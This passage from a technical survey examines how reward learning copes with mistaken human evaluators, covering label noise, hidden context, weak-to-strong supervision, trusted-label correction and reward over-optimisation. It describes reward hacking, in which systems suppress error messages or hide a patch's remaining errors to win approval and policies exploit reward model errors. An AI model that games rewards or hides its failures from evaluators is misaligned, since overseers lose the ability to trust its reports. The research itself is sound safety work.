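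An evaluator who knew exactly how the policy behaved would not be fooled on average. If the system suppresses all errors, 60% of clean logs follow a real fix, so the correct rating for a clean log is 0.2, the true average value. The evaluator in the example is wrong because their 90% belief stays the same when the policy changes.

### Correcting for known beliefs

A team that knows B can look for values that explain the ratings through B. One kind of log was not enough to separate (1, −1) from (0.8, 0.8), but a second kind might be. If it leaves the evaluator evenly split between a fix and hidden errors, its rating is 0 in the first case and 0.8 in the second. For two logs that make the evaluator believe in a fix with probabilities p and q,

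difference in ratings = (p − q) × (value of a fix − value of hidden errors).

With beliefs of 90% and 50%, the team divides the difference in ratings by the gap between the beliefs, 0.4. A smaller gap would magnify the sampling error, as a nearly singular transition matrix does.

Lang and colleagues tried this with simulated evaluators in small software installation tasks. Training that took B into account found the best policy in three of the four configurations, while ordinary training found it in none. In the fourth, a successful installation looked the same whether or not the system suppressed error messages, so the feedback could not show how the evaluator valued the suppression. Lang and colleagues attribute one of the three successes to luck, because the theory predicted ambiguity there too.

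The team also has to know B. A rating of 0.8 for a clean log would fit a 70% belief in a fix and a 30% belief in hidden errors if a fix were worth 1 and hidden errors 1/3. Lang and colleagues prove that if the correct B leaves no ambiguity, small errors in B cause only small errors in the inferred values. They acknowledge that people don't form beliefs about every detail of a complex environment, and that beliefs differ from person to person.

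### Modelling beliefs about features

Lang and Forré therefore assume that evaluators think in terms of features, such as whether a program is valid or has a security vulnerability. Each feature has an unknown weight, and an evaluator's rating is the sum of the weights of the features that seem to be present.

Suppose an evaluator rates a valid program 2 without noticing its vulnerability. This rating gives no information about the weight of vulnerabilities, so a learned reward could even favour them. Now suppose the evaluator notices the vulnerability in another valid program and rates it −3. The difference between the ratings implies a weight of −5 for vulnerabilities. A team that knows the first program has a vulnerability can conclude that the program's true value is also −3, although the evaluator approved it.

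In general, the ambiguity disappears if the real features of every possible answer are a weighted sum of feature combinations that evaluators believe they have seen. Evaluators can therefore miss a flaw in many answers, as long as they recognise it in some. If nobody ever recognises a kind of flaw, the learner can't determine its weight, just as it can't rule out a wrong diagnosis that appears in every candidate set.

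The team doesn't need the evaluators' exact list of features. Lang and Forré prove that a different model of their beliefs works if it can represent the same values and ratings and leaves no ambiguity. They suggest building one from a language model's internal activations:

1. Use a capable model's activations as the real features of an answer.
2. Approximate the evaluator's beliefs with the activations of the same model when prompted to think like a typical human evaluator, or of an earlier and less capable version.
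3. Find weights for the second set of activations that reproduce the evaluator's ratings, and apply those weights to the first set.

They have not tested this, and they call the second step the most speculative. A model that imitates a mistaken person in its output may still represent the truth internally. If it represented the vulnerability the evaluator missed, the third step would treat the evaluator's approval of that program as partly approval of the vulnerability.

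### Random flips and persuasive wrong answers

Much of the theory of noisy preferences makes a simpler assumption, that every label has the same chance ε of being reversed. Chowdhury, Kini and Natarajan (2024), in *Provably Robust DPO*, correct for this with the loss

[(1 − ε) ℓ(recorded choice) − ε ℓ(opposite choice)] / (1 − 2ε).

The backward correction described earlier can be applied to two labels. Suppose labellers prefer A to B 90% of the time, but 20% of the labels are flipped. A then wins in 74% of the recorded comparisons. Ordinary training fits that 74%, while the corrected loss recovers (0.74 − 0.2) / 0.6 = 90%. Label smoothing, a common remedy, adds the opposite choice's loss instead of subtracting it, which moves the estimate further from 90%, to 64%.

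For policies with a simple linear form, Chowdhury and colleagues prove that the shortfall in reward shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, multiplied by 1/(1 − 2ε). Matching the bound for clean labels therefore takes 2.8 times as many comparisons when 20% of labels are flipped, and 25 times as many when 40% are. The result requires the training data to cover the relevant features well. In experiments with film reviews and Anthropic's dialogue data, the corrected loss function withstood noise better than ordinary DPO or label smoothing. The theory assumes ε is known, but in practice they tune it by cross-validation.

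Correction isn't always necessary. Im and Li (2025), in *How Well Can Preference Optimization Generalize Under Noisy Feedback?*, study ordinary losses after a limited number of training steps. With enough data and preferences that are easy to tell apart, the model's error rate stays near zero until the flip rate gets close to one half. A similar result holds when labels are more random for answers closer in quality. In both noise models, the label is still more likely to favor the better answer than the worse one.

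A persuasive wrong answer reverses that. Suppose one answer in every pair is right. On 80% of pairs, evaluators pick the wrong one 10% of the time. On the other 20%, the wrong answer is persuasive and they pick it 70% of the time. The average error rate is 22%, and a team that corrects with this figure will estimate that the persuasive answer deserves to win

(0.70 − 0.22) / 0.56 = 86%

of the time. The correction more than doubles the wrong answer's lead in reward, from 0.85 to 1.79. It works by strengthening whatever the majority chose, and here the majority is wrong.

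*Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) found a similar problem with methods that try to filter out bad labels. Those designed for uniform noise struggle to detect errors that depend on features of the behaviour, and agents trained with them perform poorly.

*When Human Preferences Flip* (2025) instead trains a network to estimate a separate flip probability for each pair. Without a further restriction, the data can't determine these probabilities, just as approvals from one annotator with an unknown error rate could not show whether an answer was good. Requiring every flip probability to be below one half would identify the better answer, but that assumes no wrong answer fools most evaluators. The paper attributes most noise to outside causes, such as distraction or tampering, rather than to mistakes in human judgement.

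### When evaluators know different things

*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) uses the term "hidden context" for anything that affects people's choices but isn't an input to the reward model. In its example, most users of a college advice chatbot are well off and would rather not read about grants for low-income students, so the chatbot learns to leave out information that a minority badly needs.

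They prove that if labellers compare all pairs equally often, a Bradley–Terry fit ranks answers by their Borda count, which is an answer's average win rate against the others. This can produce odd results when the hidden context is knowledge. Suppose patch A fixes a bug but prints harmless warnings, patch B fixes part of it and hides the remaining errors, and patch C changes nothing. Some reviewers run the code and others only read the log:

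| | Run the code (60%) | Read the log (40%) |
|---|---|---|
| Best | A | B |
| Middle | B | C |
| Worst | C | A |

Option A wins 60% of its comparisons with B and 60% with C. B wins 40% against A and 100% against C. B's average of 70% is higher than A's 60%, so the reward model ranks B first. Without C, it would rank A first. *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice* (2026) lists this among the known failures of Borda count, which can fail to pick an option that would beat every other head to head.

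The fit ranks answers by their average value if hidden context adds independent noise with the same distribution to every answer, except for some unusual distributions. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, in general, no method can always recover the order of average values from comparisons that omit the context, even with unlimited data. The average is also the wrong target if evaluators differ in knowledge rather than values. The reviewers who ran the code should then count for more, but the team can give them more weight only if it records who they are or what they checked.

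Siththaranjan and colleagues propose that a reward model should at least show disagreement, by predicting a distribution of scores for each answer. They tested this on Anthropic's dialogue data, in which some labellers judged helpfulness and others harmlessness. An ordinary reward model trained on both scored the harmful answer higher for 25% of jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to trick a system into giving such answers. Using a score near the bottom of each answer's predicted distribution reduced this to 13%, while accuracy on helpfulness fell from 68% to 66%. The method detects only disagreement, so it will miss the hidden errors that reviewers all approve if they read nothing but the log.

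### Can a stronger model see past the errors?

A capable model might learn the right rule from wrong labels. Burns and colleagues reported in 2023 that a strong model trained on a weaker model's labels can outperform the weaker model, an effect called weak-to-strong generalisation. If the effect also holds with human supervisors, systematic errors matter less than the results above suggest.

*Theoretical Analysis of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2024) gives conditions under which a student must correct its supervisor. The student has to be robust, so that it gives similar examples the same label. The data have to satisfy "expansion", where correctly labelled examples have enough similar examples among the mislabelled ones. A robust student then can't reproduce the supervisor's mistakes without also getting many correctly labelled examples wrong.

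Within one class, let α be the share of labels that are wrong and d the share of examples on which the student disagrees with its supervisor. The number c measures expansion. It is 1 if the neighbours of any large group of correctly labelled examples make up at least as large a share of the mislabelled ones. A perfectly robust student that doesn't disagree too often has an error rate of at most

(d − α(2c′ − 1)) / (1 − 2c′α), where c′ = c / (1 − α + cα).

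If α and d are both 20%, the bound is 0% for c = 1, 10% for c = 0.8 and 23% for c = 0.5. An improvement on the supervisor is therefore guaranteed only when expansion is strong enough.

Whether expansion holds depends on which examples the student treats as similar. Suppose evaluators correctly reject patches that fail openly but approve patches that hide their errors. If the student represents patches by what the code does, the two kinds will be similar and it may correct the evaluators' mistake. If it represents them by their logs, the hidden failures will resemble real fixes and it will keep the mistake. A capable model can represent both, but training may well favour the wrong rule, because "approve clean logs" fits every label and the correct rule contradicts some of them.

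Recent measurements vary widely between tasks. Lang, Huang and Li (2026), in *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, trained a 14-billion-parameter Qwen model on labels from the much smaller GPT-2. The table gives accuracy in percent on science questions (SciQ) and two reading tasks:

| Task | GPT-2 | Student, ordinary training | Student, selective training | Student, true labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|
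| SciQ | 64.7 | 77.9 | 83.3 | 93.4 |
| CosmosQA | 67.2 | 72.0 | 75.1 | 89.7 |
| BoolQ | 64.9 | 65.9 | 68.6 | 89.9 |

On SciQ, ordinary training on weak labels closed 46% of the accuracy gap between GPT-2 and a student trained on true labels, but it closed only 4% on BoolQ. Burns and colleagues proposed reinforcing the student's confident predictions, but this left the student less accurate than GPT-2 on BoolQ. The selective method replaces weak labels with the student's answers wherever a classifier predicts that the student can answer correctly. The classifier requires true labels from other tasks, so part of the improvement comes from trusted data.

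The strong model can also add its own errors. *Evaluating Risks in Weak-to-Strong Alignment* (Osooli, Batool and colleagues, 2026) looked for cases where the strong model is confidently wrong while the weak model is unsure. Across four training pipelines and two preference datasets, these cases were most strongly associated with high variance in the strong model's scores. The paper suggests using this variance as an early warning.

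They also prove that the strong model's squared error, on answers drawn from the weak model, is at most (√weak error + √disagreement)². With a weak error of 0.04 and a disagreement of 0.01, the bound is 0.09. The bound is never lower than the weak model's own error, so it limits how much worse the strong model can be but can't be used to show that the strong model corrects any of the weak model's mistakes.

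### What a few trusted labels buy

A random sample of trusted labels can correct systematic errors without a model of anyone's beliefs. Suppose ordinary evaluators approve 80% of 100,000 answers. Trusted experts check a random 400 of the answers and find that 62% are right, but the ordinary evaluators had approved 79% of those 400. The evaluators overstated the share of right answers in the sample by 17 percentage points, so the corrected estimate for all the answers is 80 − 17 = 63%.

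Frankel, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *ABC-Align*, apply this idea, called prediction-powered inference, to preference training. They use it to correct labels from AI judges, but the algebra is the same for human evaluators:

risk = average loss on the evaluators' labels + average over the trusted sample of (loss on the trusted label − loss on the evaluator's label).

The second average removes the evaluators' bias in expectation, whether their errors are random or systematic.

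Adding the evaluators' labels makes the estimate modestly more precise. If the evaluators' only mistake is to approve wrong answers, the estimate of 63% has a standard error of 1.9 points, compared with 2.4 for the 400 expert labels alone. A team would need about 670 expert labels to match that precision without the evaluators. Collecting more of the evaluators' labels barely helps, because nearly all the remaining error comes from the small sample of expert labels. Frankel and colleagues prove a similar result for training. With n trusted labels, the variance of an unbiased gradient has a floor proportional to 1/n, unless the trusted and untrusted gradients are perfectly correlated.

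ABC-Align gets below this floor by accepting some bias. It gives the correction a weight a, which leaves a fraction 1 − a of the bias in place. With unlimited untrusted labels, the best weight is

a = B² / (B² + S/n),

where B is now the size of the bias in the gradient and S is the variance of the trusted gradient that the untrusted one cannot predict. If B is 0.1 and S is 1, the best weight is 0.5 with 100 trusted labels and 0.9 with 900. At 0.5, the expected squared error is half that of the best unbiased method. In experiments with models of up to 3 billion parameters, Frankel and colleagues report better results than earlier methods that combine trusted and untrusted labels.

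The trade may be bad for persuasive wrong answers, because B measures the average bias over all examples. If evaluators are badly wrong about 1% of answers and right about the rest, B will be small, and with few trusted labels the method will leave most of that error uncorrected.

### When the experts use AI too

Trusted labels are expensive, so a team may want to give its experts an AI assistant. For *Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety*, Shi, Christ and colleagues (2026) collected 35,613 judgements from 416 people on 3,957 questions relevant to oversight, such as whether an AI agent's plan is unsafe. Each human answer is the most common answer among three raters.

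Without help, people were right on 62.5% of the questions and Anthropic's Sonnet model on 65.3%, but they made different mistakes. People were right where Sonnet was wrong on 12.7% of all questions. Some raters then saw three candidate answers from Sonnet, with reasons and in random order. Others worked through subtasks that Google's Gemini had set and often already filled in. The table gives the human accuracy in percent:

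| | All questions | Questions the assisting model got wrong |
|---|---|---|
| No help, compared with Sonnet | 62.5 | 36.7 |
| Candidate answers from Sonnet | 61.7 | 20.6 |
| No help, compared with Gemini | 62.5 | 36.2 |
| Subtasks from Gemini | 64.5 | 21.8 |

Overall accuracy barely changed, but people corrected far fewer of the model's errors. With Sonnet's help, the share of all questions that people got right and Sonnet got wrong fell from 12.7% to about 7%. On detailed unsafe plans, accuracy fell from 89.7% to 81.2% with Sonnet's candidates and to 84.9% with Gemini's subtasks. The study compared conditions but did not establish that the assistance caused the differences.

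If AI assistance leads experts to adopt the model's mistakes, those experts are a poor source of trusted labels for correcting the same model. The correction depends on the difference between the trusted label and the model's label, which is zero wherever both contain the same mistake. Replacing the experts with a second AI model may not help either, because Sonnet's errors were more strongly correlated with Gemini's (0.60) than with those of unassisted people (0.41).

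## Does a consistent reward model stay reliable once a policy is optimised against it?

With a consistent method, a reward model's average error shrinks as the training data grow, but that average is over answers like those in the data. Policy training makes the answers with the highest estimated rewards more likely. Some of these answers score highly only because the reward model overrates them, and they may be so rare in the training data that they hardly affect the average error.

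### How a small average error grows

Suppose the reference policy gives three kinds of answer, and the reward model is wrong only about the rarest kind:

| Kind of answer | Share | True reward | Estimated reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 79.9% | 0 | 0 |
| Good | 20% | 1 | 1 |
| Persuasive but wrong | 0.1% | −1 | 4 |

The average error is 0.001 × 5 = 0.005, and the correlation between estimated and true rewards is 0.93. By the formula in the opening section, the best policy for the estimated rewards multiplies each share by e^(r/β) and rescales the results to add up to 1:

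| β | Share of persuasive wrong answers | Average estimated reward | Average true reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No training | 0.1% | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 2 | 0.7% | 0.32 | 0.28 |
| 1 | 3.9% | 0.55 | 0.35 |
| 0.7 | 15.7% | 1.06 | 0.27 |
| 0.5 | 56.7% | 2.55 | −0.29 |

Light training helps because it makes good answers more common. Stronger training does harm, even though the estimated reward keeps rising. Training on the true rewards with a β of 0.5 would have given an average reward of 0.65, so the regret (the value lost compared with the best policy) is more than 0.9. A small training error therefore doesn't guarantee a small regret.

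As 1/β increases, the average true reward changes at a rate equal to the covariance between true and estimated rewards under the current policy. In the example, this covariance is positive at first and becomes negative once persuasive wrong answers are common. Some errors don't have this effect. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) points out that if a reward model overrates every answer by the same amount, it still ranks them correctly, so choosing the highest-scoring answer does no harm.

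The coverage coefficient C described earlier, applied here to whole answers, limits how far the error can grow:

average error under the new policy ≤ C × average error in training.

At β = 0.5, C is 56.7% / 0.1% = 567, so the average error is 567 × 0.005, or about 2.8. The KL penalty keeps C below e^(range of estimated rewards / β), which is about 3,000 here. Consistency therefore carries over to the new policy in the limit if β is fixed, scores are bounded and the training answers came from the reference policy. But if the training error shrinks at the usual rate of 1/√n, offsetting a factor of 567 takes about 320,000 times as many labels.

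### Coverage and pessimism

Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, studied this problem for rewards that are a weighted sum of d known features, assuming that labellers follow the Bradley–Terry model. With n comparisons, the error of the maximum-likelihood fit shrinks like √(d/n). However, this error measure gives little weight to features on which the compared answers rarely differed. They construct a problem with four possible answers in which the policy that always picks the highest estimated reward loses at least 0.1 on average, however large n is.

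For a simpler example, suppose that all but one of the n comparisons are between A and B, and the last is between A and C, whose true score is one point below A's. C wins that comparison 27% of the time. When it does, the fit raises C's score as far as the range allows, and the policy picks C. More comparisons between A and B would reduce the average error without correcting C's score.

Zhu and colleagues' remedy is a pessimistic estimator:

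1. Fit the feature weights by maximum likelihood.
2. Keep every set of weights close enough to the fit that the true weights are among them with high probability.
3. Rate each policy by its lowest average reward over all these weights, and choose the policy with the highest rating.

For linear rewards, the rating equals the estimated reward minus a penalty that is larger where comparisons are scarce. With 10,000 comparisons in the example, C's penalty relative to A is about 100 times B's. The penalty needs a reference point because adding the same constant to the reward of every answer to a prompt doesn't change how the answers compare. Without one, the penalty can become arbitrarily large even for an answer that labellers compared often.

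Zhu and colleagues prove that the pessimistic policy's regret is at most a constant times √(d/n), multiplied by a number that measures how well the comparisons cover the best policy's answers. The comparisons don't have to cover any other policy's answers. If they don't cover the best policy's answers, the same bound holds relative to any policy whose answers they do cover. However, the method may not choose C even when C is the best answer.

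This estimator can't be used directly with a neural network, whose features change during training. Zhu and colleagues see the KL penalty as a practical substitute, since it keeps the policy near answers that the data cover. A team that can still collect feedback could instead ask annotators to compare the pairs whose differences the existing comparisons cover worst.

### Over-optimisation in experiments

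Measuring over-optimisation requires true rewards, which human feedback doesn't supply. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) therefore used a "gold" reward model in place of people. It labelled the comparisons for training other reward models, called proxies, and then scored the policies optimised against them. Over-optimisation appeared both with reinforcement learning and with best-of-n sampling, which generates n answers and returns the one with the highest proxy score. The gold score rose at first and then fell as the policy moved away from its starting point. Later work writes the curve as

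gold score = d (a − b log d), where d = √KL,

and a and b depend on the proxy's size and training data. The score peaks at log d = a/b − 1. A KL penalty raised the proxy score at a given distance from the starting policy but did not measurably improve the gold score at that distance. So the penalty can stop training earlier, but in that experiment it did not steer the policy towards better answers.

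Training the policy directly on comparisons, without a separate reward model, doesn't solve the problem. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms* (2024) found that the same curve fits these methods, using GPT-4's judgements as a stand-in for true quality. Correcting for answer length did not remove the decline in quality and may have worsened it.

These experiments didn't establish how the peak depends on the number of comparisons, M. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, derive a limit. If true rewards are independent and normally distributed with standard deviation σ, and K is the allowed KL divergence from the starting policy, no policy can gain more than

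σ √(2 min{K, log(1 + 2pM)}).

Here p is the chance that an answer in the dataset is also a possible answer to a new prompt. The limit on M arises because the data contain no information about answers that nobody compared. M comparisons involve at most 2M answers, of which about 2pM are possible answers to the new prompt, and the best of N normal draws exceeds the average by at most about σ√(2 log N). By this theory, the KL budget should grow only logarithmically with the number of comparisons.

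To test the formula, Aouad and colleagues used a 70-billion-parameter gold model and proxies with 0.6 to 4 billion parameters, trained on M comparisons, with M ranging from 600 to 300,000. The highest gold score that each proxy reached followed √log M closely, with R² between 0.97 and 0.99. When random Bradley–Terry noise reversed a third of the labels, R² was about 0.95 to 0.96. For the smallest proxy, log M fit almost as well, so the exact form is less certain than the slow growth. Going from 600 to 300,000 comparisons raises √log M by only 40%, and doubling it requires increasing the number of comparisons from M to M⁴.

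Each peak was found by checking the gold scores, which a team relying on human feedback cannot do. The label noise depended only on the gap in quality, so the experiment doesn't show how quickly performance improves when evaluators repeatedly make the same mistake.

In *Rubric Dropout* (2026), a policy trained on medical questions with rubrics (lists of grading criteria) reached its best gold score, 31.2%, around step 240. By step 600 its gold score had fallen below that, while its proxy score had risen to 72%. The gold scores came from a different set of medical questions, where the paper finds the damage largest.

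In *Better Call Reward* (2026), a study of legal reasoning, accuracy on 84 held-out questions fell from 50% at training step 15 to 33% at step 45, while the proxy reward rose. The logged KL divergence was still below 0.01, so only an extremely tight KL limit would have stopped training in time. On a set of 320 questions, the fully trained model got 141 wrong that it had previously answered correctly, and corrected only 4 of its earlier errors. Its answers also became longer, with more citations and legal jargon.

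The problem may not show up in validation accuracy beforehand. According to the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026), reward models that reason before giving a score consistently beat those that score immediately when tested on validation tasks, but this advantage shrank and often reversed when researchers optimised a policy against them. The more accurate reward models in the ImplicitRM experiment did produce better policies, but over only 20 training steps.

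### Why weak labels make it worse

Suppose a team picks the highest-scoring of 100 equally good answers. If the errors in the scores are independent and normally distributed, the winner's score is too high by about 2.5 standard deviations on average. In the earlier example with four options, rejections had 3.9 times the variance of true labels. If the variance of a reward model's errors grows by the same factor, their standard deviation roughly doubles, and so does the average error in the winner's score.

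When the answers differ in quality, noise also makes the choice worse. Suppose true quality varies with a standard deviation of 1 and the noise has variance v. The winner's estimated lead over the average answer is then 2.5 × √(1 + v), and its true lead is 2.5 / √(1 + v):

| Labels | Noise variance | Estimated lead | True lead |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unlimited true labels | 0 | 2.5 | 2.5 |
| True labels | 1 | 3.5 | 1.8 |
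| Same number of rejections | 3.9 | 5.6 | 1.1 |

The team with rejections sees the largest apparent improvement but gets the smallest actual improvement. Its winner is still better than an average answer, and with this kind of noise, adding candidates never lowers the winner's expected quality.

Quality falls only if the errors are larger or more positive for some kinds of bad answer than for others. Uneven coverage can cause this. Suppose half of the candidates are of a type with a ninth as many labels as the rest. The noise in their scores has three times the standard deviation, so when all candidates are equally good, the highest-scoring candidate will almost always be of that type. If that type is somewhat worse on average, selection will still favour it.

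Systematic mistakes have a similar effect. *Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (2026) describes a learned reward as a mixture of true acceptability and a spurious feature that happened to earn approval in the training data. Policy training raises the probability of both, and the paper gives an example where this training lowers the share of acceptable answers even though the reward looked predictive in training. *Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) reports an actual case in which a reward model learned to score responses with apologies highly, the policy apologised persistently, and training collapsed.

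The uneven approvals and persuasive wrong answers described earlier can teach a reward model such features too.

### Choosing for the worst case

Zhu and colleagues use pessimism to handle uncertainty from limited data. Even with unlimited data, weak labels can leave several rewards that fit equally well. *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) proposes keeping all of these rewards and choosing the option that does best under the least favourable one.

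They treat each piece of feedback as a constraint on the true reward. A comparison in which trajectory 2 is at least as good as trajectory 1, for example, excludes every reward that gives trajectory 1 the higher total. The rewards that satisfy all the constraints form the feasible set. The intended use determines a loss L(r, x), which is the cost of choosing x if r is the true reward. If x is a policy, the loss can be its regret. The robust choice is the x that minimises

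max L(r, x) over all r in the feasible set.

The smallest achievable value of this maximum is the "uninformativeness" of the feedback for that use. Skalse and colleagues' test, described earlier, shows only whether the remaining ambiguity is harmless, while uninformativeness also measures how harmful it could be.

Take a patient for whom evaluators always write "lymphoma or tuberculosis". One feasible reward favours lymphoma and the other tuberculosis. Suppose the system can also recommend a biopsy, which is worth 0.6 in either case:

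| Answer | Reward if lymphoma is right | Reward if tuberculosis is right | Worst-case regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lymphoma | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Tuberculosis | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Biopsy first | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.4 |

Ordinary reward learning settles on one feasible reward, perhaps because of how training started, and never recommends the biopsy, which is the robust choice. Averaging the two feasible rewards gives 0.5, 0.5 and 0.6, which also favours the biopsy, although the average is not feasible. Lazzati and Metelli note that, in general, the best single reward to hand over may be one that the feedback rules out.

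Regret depends on the unknown scale of the rewards but not on the unknown constant added to them. Lazzati and Metelli limit the scale by assuming that all rewards lie between 0 and 1.

Their algorithm, Rob-ReL, handles a narrower task than choosing a policy. It estimates how strongly someone prefers one given policy to another, in three steps:

1. Find the feasible reward that makes the first policy's advantage as large as possible. Call this advantage M.
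2. Find the feasible reward that makes it as small as possible. Call this m.
3. Report the midpoint, (M + m)/2, with a worst-case error of (M − m)/2.

The first two steps are convex optimisation problems. The algorithm can use comparisons of trajectories, comparisons of policies, and demonstrations by experts whose maximum shortfall from the best policy is known. Lazzati and Metelli prove that the amount of data and computation it needs grows only polynomially with the size of the problem. They assume that there are finitely many situations and actions, that all the feedback is correct, and that some reward satisfies every constraint with some margin.

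In an illustration of Rob-ReL, a driver passes balls, squares and triangles on a three-lane road, and a simulated person called Alice values them at 0.7, 0.1 and 0.2. Her true preference for always steering right over always steering left is 0.39. After six pieces of feedback, the feasible values ranged from −0.62 to 1.02, so Rob-ReL's estimate of 0.20 had a worst-case error of 0.82. Picking an arbitrary feasible reward could have given an error of 1.64. But the range includes zero, so the feedback was not enough to determine which policy Alice preferred.

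Choosing for the worst case can give worse results on average when some feasible rewards are much more plausible than others. If 90% of such patients have lymphoma, answering "lymphoma" is worth 0.9 on average, and always recommending the biopsy is worth 0.3 less. Lazzati and Metelli consider the worst case because the feedback provides no probabilities for the feasible rewards. If the feasible set is large, every choice may have an unacceptable worst case, and the team then has to collect more feedback or accept a weaker guarantee.

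The guarantee also depends on the true reward being in the feasible set. If evaluators consistently prefer persuasive wrong answers and the team treats their comparisons as correct, the constraints exclude the true reward, and the calculated worst case can be too optimistic.

### The alignment dimension

Choosing a good answer doesn't always require learning the whole reward. In *Towards a theory of inference-time alignment with unknown rewards*, Hanneke, Wang and Xu (2026) study when a learner can learn to pick a good answer from k candidates. They assume that every answer is either good or bad, the true reward belongs to a known class, and the reference policy gives a good answer to each prompt with probability at least γ. Each training prompt comes with k sampled answers, labelled good or bad.

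Hanneke and colleagues prove that learning is possible if and only if the reward class has a finite "alignment dimension". The class shatters d pairs of answers, each pair belonging to one prompt, if for each of the 2^d ways to choose one answer from every pair, some reward in the class accepts the chosen answers and rejects the others. The alignment dimension is the largest d for which the class shatters some set of d pairs.

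A class can have a dimension of zero even if its rewards are impossible to learn. Suppose every prompt has two possible answers. The first is always good, and the second may be good or bad, with no pattern across prompts. No finite dataset reveals whether the second answer is good for a new prompt. But a system can choose the first answer whenever it is a candidate. If it isn't, and the candidates include a good answer, the second must be good.

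Two familiar strategies can fail even when the dimension is finite. In another example, the answers to each prompt are numbered, and only those up to an unknown cut-off are good. A learner that decides in advance which answers to accept can't know the cut-off for a new prompt, but one that picks the lowest-numbered candidate will always choose a good answer if there is one among the candidates. A reward model with graded scores could learn to give lower-numbered answers higher scores, but Hanneke and colleagues leave open whether graded scores are enough in general.

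Pessimism fails in a third example. For every prompt but one, the first answer is always good and the second is uncertain. For the exceptional prompt, it is the other way round. The learner doesn't know which prompt is the exception, so for a new prompt, neither answer is good under every compatible reward. A pessimistic rule, which accepts only answers that are certainly good, therefore rejects both. Always choosing the first answer would be wrong for at most one prompt.

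The proposed method learns to compare answers by training on pairs with exactly one good answer. For a new prompt, it compares every pair of candidates in a tournament and picks the answer with the most wins. If it judges every pair of a good and a bad answer correctly, each good answer beats all the bad ones. A bad answer can beat only the other bad ones, so it always has fewer wins than any good answer.

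For an error rate of at most ε, the method needs about (1/γ) log(2/ε) candidates. With γ = 20% and ε = 5%, that is 19. Apart from constants and logarithmic factors, the number of training prompts is

(k²/ε) × (d + log(1/δ)),

where δ is the permitted chance of an unlucky training set. The factor k² is the price of selection: with 19 candidates there are 171 pairs, and an error in any of them could decide the tournament. The proof can bound this price because the candidates at test time come from the same reference policy as the training answers. It doesn't cover reinforcement learning that changes the policy.

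The theory also assumes that every sampled answer is correctly labelled as good or bad, which is more complete feedback than most of this report's settings provide. Hanneke and colleagues leave learning from one labelled answer per prompt, and from ordinary preferences, as open problems.

### Aligned-PAC learning

In *Alignment via Generalization*, Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua (2026) replace the single reward with many specific requirements. They call this Aligned-PAC learning, after "probably approximately correct" learning, the standard theory of how many examples a learner needs. Each requirement has its own loss, distribution of examples and maximum acceptable average loss. For a medical system, one requirement might concern urgent cases and another the confidence of its diagnoses. The aim is to minimise the chance that the system violates a requirement drawn at random from a larger population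 of requirements. Doing better than the threshold on one requirement can't compensate for failing another.

Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua's strongest results concern testing a finished system. A team draws new requirements from the population, collects fresh examples for each, and accepts the system only if its average loss meets every threshold. Suppose the team wants to detect systems that miss more than 5% of requirements by more than 0.1, on a scale from 0 to 1. By their bound, testing 120 requirements with 35 examples each gives such a system at most a 5% chance of passing. The number of requirements and examples needed doesn't depend on the model's size or how the team trained it.

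The gap between the training requirements and the whole population is measured by the average squared amount by which the system exceeds each threshold. Estimating this gap to within ε takes on the order of 1/ε² new requirements and 1/ε² examples, and no method can improve on this by more than a constant factor.

These tests use the answers that the optimised system gives, so they don't need the original training data to cover those answers. But they require a correct loss for each answer. If the evaluators who compute the loss miss the same flaw as those who trained the reward model, the system can pass despite having it. The team also needs new requirements each time it uses the results to change the system.

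Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua propose a training method called "proxy-boosting". Each round trains a model on a weighted mixture of requirements, then raises the weights of the requirements that model fails. The final system picks one of these models at random for each use. They prove that its expected loss meets every training requirement if a single model could meet them all with some margin and every round finds a nearly optimal model for its mixture. With 120 requirements, an effective margin of 0.1 and 95% confidence, the simplest version of their bound requires about 25,000 rounds.

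The theorem covers only the requirements used in training. Shalev-Shwartz and Shashua leave open how many requirements a system must meet before it is likely to meet new ones, and how to choose a population of requirements that reflects what people want. They suggest an AI agent could help write the requirements, but it might share blind spots with the system being trained.
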